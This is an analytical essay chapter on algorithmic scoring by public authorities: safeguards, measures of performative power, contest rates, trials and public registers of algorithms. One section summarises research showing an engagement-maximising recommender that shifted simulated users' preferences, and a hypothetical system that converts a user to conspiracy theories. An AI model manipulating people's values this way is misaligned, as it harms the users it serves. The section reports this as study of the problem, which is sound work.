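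## Safeguards in design and ways to detect steering

An authority can build limits on its own influence into a scheme from the start, without waiting for a law. The useful limits each block a particular kind of pressure.

### Limits on points

A cap on the points that one activity can earn stops people from quickly making up for serious misconduct with easy good deeds. In Meritown, 300 hours of volunteering cancelled the 50-point penalty for abusing a family member. If volunteering could add no more than 10 points a year, recovering those points would take five years. A cap also reduces the advantage of people with plenty of free time, such as the retired women of Longshan.

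Expiry dates limit how long a bad record can affect someone, though they somewhat weaken deterrence. If a low grade means a resident loses a perk worth 20 a month, she loses 1,200 under a five-year penalty and 240 under a one-year penalty. When good points expire, the pressure on people increases, as it did for Meritown's public servants, who had to keep volunteering. A city that wants to steer people less should therefore let penalties expire quickly and make earned points last longer.

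Keeping each score within one service stops small rewards from adding up. Suppose a resident values the time and effort needed to reach a good score at 400. She will ignore a library discount worth 50. But if ten services each attach a perk worth 50 to the same score, the perks total 500 and she complies, although no single office decided to put that much pressure on her. Separation also limits the effect of mistakes, because a wrong entry at the library can't keep her child out of the after-school club.

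People who decline a scheme also need a service as good as the one they had before, or going without the reward becomes a penalty. A hospital in Xiamen could guard against this by publishing waiting times for patients with and without an Egret score, and reopening payment desks whenever the wait for those without one rose above its old level. These measures would use up some of the savings that made the scheme attractive, so the hospital would be tempted to skip them.

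### Choices and reasons in writing

Publishing the value choices behind a rule makes it harder to pass the rule off as neutral. The welfare office that refused Eva a grant could state on one page that it ranks applicants by how far a grant lowers their risk of eviction. It could also name the manager who chose this goal over helping the poorest first, and disclose that the other goal would have changed who received one of the two grants. Eva would then know whom to argue with. The effect of such a page on trust is unclear, because Henning and Langenbach tested explanations of the criteria, not admissions that somebody had chosen them.

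Giving people reasons for each decision lets them check the facts. The evidence that this helps is mostly about whether people accept decisions. Case-specific reasons led people to rate machines as fairer, and players in Munich behaved better under a transparent score. But a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a wrong result, so an authority should look at who appeals. For example, without reasons, 10 per cent of people might appeal whether their decision is right or wrong. If giving reasons raises that figure to 30 per cent for wrong decisions and lowers it to 5 per cent for right ones, the reasons have informed people. A fall to 5 per cent for both would mean that the reasons had only placated them.

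Documents written for auditors may not help applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied a Canadian system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. The immigration department had published an outside review of the system and an impact assessment, a questionnaire whose mostly fixed answers produce a score and an impact level from I to IV. The paper compared these documents with Reddit discussions in which applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how the department decided. It found that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting, which mattered a great deal to applicants. People who post on Reddit may be unusually worried or unlucky, but the questionnaire was not designed to tell any applicant what had counted against them.

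### An official who can overrule

A program can't take account of information its form leaves out, so someone must be able to correct the result. Australia's aged-care assessment tool lacked this safeguard. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor with the power to overrule the tool could have moved such a patient up the queue the same day. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the government instead announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease on 3 June 2026, seven months after the tool became mandatory, because the tool had repeatedly failed to identify their cases as urgent.

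Figures on reviews also suggest that second looks are worthwhile. Liao counts 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Result confirmed | 92 |
| Result varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

Of the results that reviewers either confirmed or changed, they changed 59 per cent. The error rate among all assessments is probably lower, because people with strong cases have more reason to request a review. The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some people may have accepted an explanation and others may have given up or died.

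The department has since let assessors edit the answers after an assessment, but the algorithm still sets the funding. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* says this avoids the deeper questions about the tool. Editing could also make the records less reliable. An assessor who is sure that the funding is too low may be tempted to change the answers until the algorithm produces the amount they think is right, and the altered answers would then make the algorithm look accurate in later checks.

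The argument for locking the result is that it treats people consistently. According to EconoTimes, the department argues that standardisation shares limited funding equitably. Officials with discretion can use it unevenly, as Kentucky's judges did with risk scores, and human checks did not protect the Dutch families accused of fraud. But consistency is less valuable when the measurements are doubtful. The Australian tool combines 11 assessments, each with its own error rate, and Hindustan Times points out that these errors compound.

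The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision where the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. To prevent favouritism, an office could require a written reason for each override and check a random sample of cases, including some without overrides. It could also test whether officials pay attention by adding files with deliberately wrong results to their queue and correcting them before anyone is affected. If officials catch only 10 of 50, their review offers little protection.

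Australia may soon need such checks more. In July 2026, iTnews reported on a disability insurance bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgement.

### Measuring the power to steer

Safeguards describe how a scheme should work. To find out how strongly it actually steers people, researchers can borrow a measure designed for digital platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that an operator could cause by changing its rule:

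*P* = max over *f* in *F* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ᶠ(*u*))]

*F* is the set of rules the operator could adopt. For each of the *N* people, *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now and *z*ᶠ(*u*) is what they would do under rule *f*. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, for example in hours or dollars, and E averages over chance. The formula averages these distances over the *N* people and gives the rule with the largest average.

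Suppose a city with four residents rewards volunteering with points and could either double the points or end them. The table gives each resident's monthly hours.

| Resident | Now | Points doubled | Points ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance from now | – | 2 | 3 |

The city's performative power is 3 hours. Nobody can observe this directly, because the same resident can't live under two rules at once. A trial would compare group averages and find that ending the points lowers volunteering by 2 hours, from 5 to 3. It would miss part of the change because resident C, whom the points had put off, would volunteer more, offsetting some of the decline among the others. Trials therefore give a lower bound on performative power, especially since the city may have other options that nobody has tried.

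Investigators can use the measure without knowing what the operator wants or whether it has succeeded. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, notes that they can use it to look ahead or to assess past conduct. But a high figure isn't evidence of wrongdoing. A new speed limit outside a school should change behaviour a great deal, and the measure doesn't distinguish that change from one produced by a trick.

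The theory also supports the safeguard of offering people who opt out an ordinary service with no score attached. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues show that a monopoly's power comes from how much people will put up with to keep using its service, and that this power is greatest when the monopoly can personalise its decisions. Competition reduces it, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services may have none. A city seldom has a competitor, so the ordinary service is the closest thing to one that its residents can get.

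### An experiment on search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the order of Google's search results affects clicks, without the company's help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When ads or shopping boxes accompanied the lower position, the loss was 66 per cent.

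In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Google disputed the Commission's analysis of how position affects clicks. The experiment later measured this effect by random assignment, using searches people were making anyway. However, it had few participants, and a click on a web page is a minor decision.

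The method could work for a government portal, where an extension might change the order in which childcare providers appear. The extension can't change who gets a benefit or how many points an hour of volunteering earns. To study the effects of those decisions, researchers need the authority's cooperation or variation that already exists.

### Trials of the incentive and the label

The most direct way to test an incentive is to leave some people out at random. A city that can't afford to enrol everyone at once could choose the first neighbourhoods by lottery. Testing honours works better with whole neighbourhoods than with individuals, because a public ranking also affects the people who see it. The city should measure volunteering from charities' attendance records rather than from its own points, which residents may have inflated.

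A trial of an incentive scheme should also keep measuring behaviour after the rewards stop. Suppose 10 per cent of residents volunteer in two groups of neighbourhoods, and one group is then offered points for volunteering. In that group, the figure rises to 16 per cent during the scheme and falls to 7 per cent once the points end, while the other group stays at 10 per cent. The points increased volunteering while they lasted but left fewer people willing to volunteer without them, and a trial that ended with the scheme would show only the increase.

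A tax office could test whether a machine's reputation affects how people respond to penalties by randomly assigning cases to staff or software, but the result would be unclear if the two made different mistakes. A cleaner method is to have both an official and a program assess each case, and keep only the cases where they agree. Half the letters would then say that an official had assessed the case, and half that an automated system had. Both statements would be true, but each would omit the other assessment. The office should therefore tell everyone about both assessments before the appeal deadline, and count only the responses made before it tells them.

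### A log of rule changes

An authority can use a scoring rule for political ends without altering any decisions by hand, for example by adding rewards during a campaign, as Meritown did. Outsiders could look for a pattern if a public log recorded the date of every change to the rule, the old and new wording, the reason and the person who approved it. For a self-adjusting system, the log would have to include changes made by the software.

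Suppose a city changes its rules 24 times in two years, and election campaigns and official propaganda drives take up a quarter of that time. If the timing were unrelated to politics, about 6 changes would fall in those periods. If 14 did, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce 14 or more in only about one in 2,000 such cases. The calculation assumes that the changes are independent, which they may not be if a new budget brings several at once. Researchers should also fix their list of political dates before they look at the log, because otherwise they could choose dates that fit the changes.

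Even a clear pattern would need interpretation. Higher penalties for drunk driving might be a proper part of a road safety campaign, but a new penalty for petitioning in the month before an election would be much harder to justify.

Outsiders can keep a log of this kind wherever the rules are public. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* follows one regulator's statement about its use of AI. The site has recorded 11 versions since November 2025, 3 of them with substantive changes, and uses an AI model to summarise them. In June 2026 the regulator dropped a commitment not to plan AI for services that the public might deal with directly, and now says only that it does not currently use AI in this way. A reader who saw only the latest version would not know that the commitment had been weakened. But the tracker covers what agencies state about their systems, and an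 agency could change a threshold without changing its statement.

### Working out the contest rate

An office can estimate its contest rate, the share of wrong decisions that people challenge, by checking a random sample. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions that go against people, and 400 of them appeal. Independent checkers re-examine 500 of the 10,000 decisions, chosen at random, and find that 100 are wrong. That is one in five, so about 2,000 of the 10,000 are probably wrong. The checkers also go through the 400 appeals and find that 150 concern wrong decisions. The contest rate is

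150 ÷ 2,000 = 7.5 per cent.

About 1,850 wrong decisions have gone unchallenged. The checkers looked at only 500 files, so the true number of wrong decisions could plausibly be between 1,650 and 2,350, and the contest rate between about 6 and 9 per cent.

The checkers need more information than the program had. If they only confirm that the software applied its rule to last year's tax return, they will miss Gita, who has lost her job since. They also shouldn't know the original result or whether the person appealed. Nobody has run such a check on Australia's aged-care tool, so a contest rate can't be calculated from the 989 requests. Social Mag reports that the Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but EconoTimes notes that those involved an earlier version.

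At a contest rate of 7.5 per cent, people let most errors stand. They may trust the computer, have lost their payslips or not know that they can appeal. The label test can help separate these causes. Suppose the 10,000 letters had carried the two labels at random, with about 1,000 wrong decisions under each. If 75 people in each group contested them, the machine's reputation made no difference, and the office should look at its forms and deadlines. If 50 did so under the machine label and 100 under the human one, the machine label halved the contest rate, because the letters and the difficulty of appealing were otherwise the same.

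That still wouldn't prove that people saw the machine as neutral, because some might have thought that arguing with a computer was pointless. Researchers could use a short survey to ask those who did not appeal whether they believed the decision was right, though some will have convinced themselves of their answer.

### Changes in what people want

The four tests measure behaviour, but a system that people use for years may also change what they value, as when a resident comes to care more about points than about her neighbours. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect such changes in users of software that recommends content. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a different recommender. They compared the predicted preferences with what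 users wanted at the start and with what they would have come to want under random recommendations.

The study used simulated users, so the researchers knew the users' true preferences. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement. A second was penalised in training for choosing items that users would have disliked under either baseline. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

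| Preferences used as the yardstick | Engagement only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender was better by the usual measure, but it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and what they chose was worth nothing by their original standards. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people are more complicated.

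Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that choosing the baseline is the hard part. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but once he becomes a believer, he rates each further exposure +100. His ratings total 300 over five rounds, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings at the time he gives them will convert him.

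Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also stop people from changing for the better. A therapy chatbot that held to a patient's starting preferences might encourage the unhealthy thoughts he came in with. The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until he gets fit, so welcome changes can't be identified from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the system's goal. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

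A government could avoid part of the difficulty by comparing residents in the scheme with people outside it. Every six months, it could ask a random sample of both groups what they would do if there were no points. The comparison would show what the scheme had changed, but not whether the change was good. Surveys may also be safer than a model that predicts each resident's preferences, because an authority could use a model of how its incentives change people's values to change those values on purpose.

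### Public registers of algorithms

People can test a system only if they know it exists. Britain publishes standard records of how and why public bodies use algorithmic tools, and made them mandatory for central government in 2024. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* put the number at 125 in spring 2026, and the government website's index, *Document type*, now lists 155.

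This is real progress, but large gaps remain. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. That target left out any tool identified later, and the many public bodies attached to departments. Those bodies must also publish if they fall within the rules, but for the rest of the public sector the records are only recommended, as a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also recognises reasons to withhold information, such as law enforcement, commercial interests and the risk that people will game the tool. Fraud detection tools, which are among the kind that can do people most harm, could fall under all three.

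The government has evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is a sensible aim, but a register that works properly should reduce trust in a bad system. People can't judge how strongly a tool steers them from a description of its purpose, so each record would be more useful if it also included the number of adverse decisions, the error rate in a random check and the share of decisions that people contest.

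Australia has fewer disclosures to build on. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that, of 23 agencies, four disclosed their automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. One regulator stated that it used no AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. A fee calculator needn't be AI, so the statement may have been accurate, but a register limited to AI would then omit the calculator. Disclosing that a decision is automated also does not explain how it is made. The health department was one of the four agencies that disclosed, yet the Ombudsman called its aged-care tool a "technological black box".

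### Tests without the state's help

Auditors, courts and ombudsmen are the natural choice to run these tests because, unlike most advisory bodies, they can demand files. Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026, comments on projects, but its chair says in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that it cannot give assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly.

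If the authority refuses to cooperate, outside researchers can sometimes use a cut-off in the rules instead of a randomised trial. Hardt and colleagues propose this for platforms, comparing items that narrowly get a better display position with items that narrowly miss it. Slemrod and colleagues did something similar with Pakistani taxpayers near rank 100. For a city score, researchers would need records of people on either side of a grade boundary, which residents might supply voluntarily.

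A legal charity could estimate the contest rate by surveying random households and checking the paperwork of those that had received an adverse decision. The survey would find few wrong decisions, so the estimate would be imprecise. If lawyers found 40 wrong decisions and 3 of the people affected had appealed, the estimate would again be 7.5 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent. Checking only people who come to the charity for help would be cheaper but much less reliable, because they have already decided to complain.

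The label test is the hardest to run from outside, because only the authority can send its letters. Researchers could show volunteers imaginary letters, but people may act differently when they really owe the debt. In a country that punishes critics, even the household survey could put respondents at risk, so researchers may have to rely on published rules. Meritown's documents showed its penalties for petitioning, but not how many residents kept quiet because of them.
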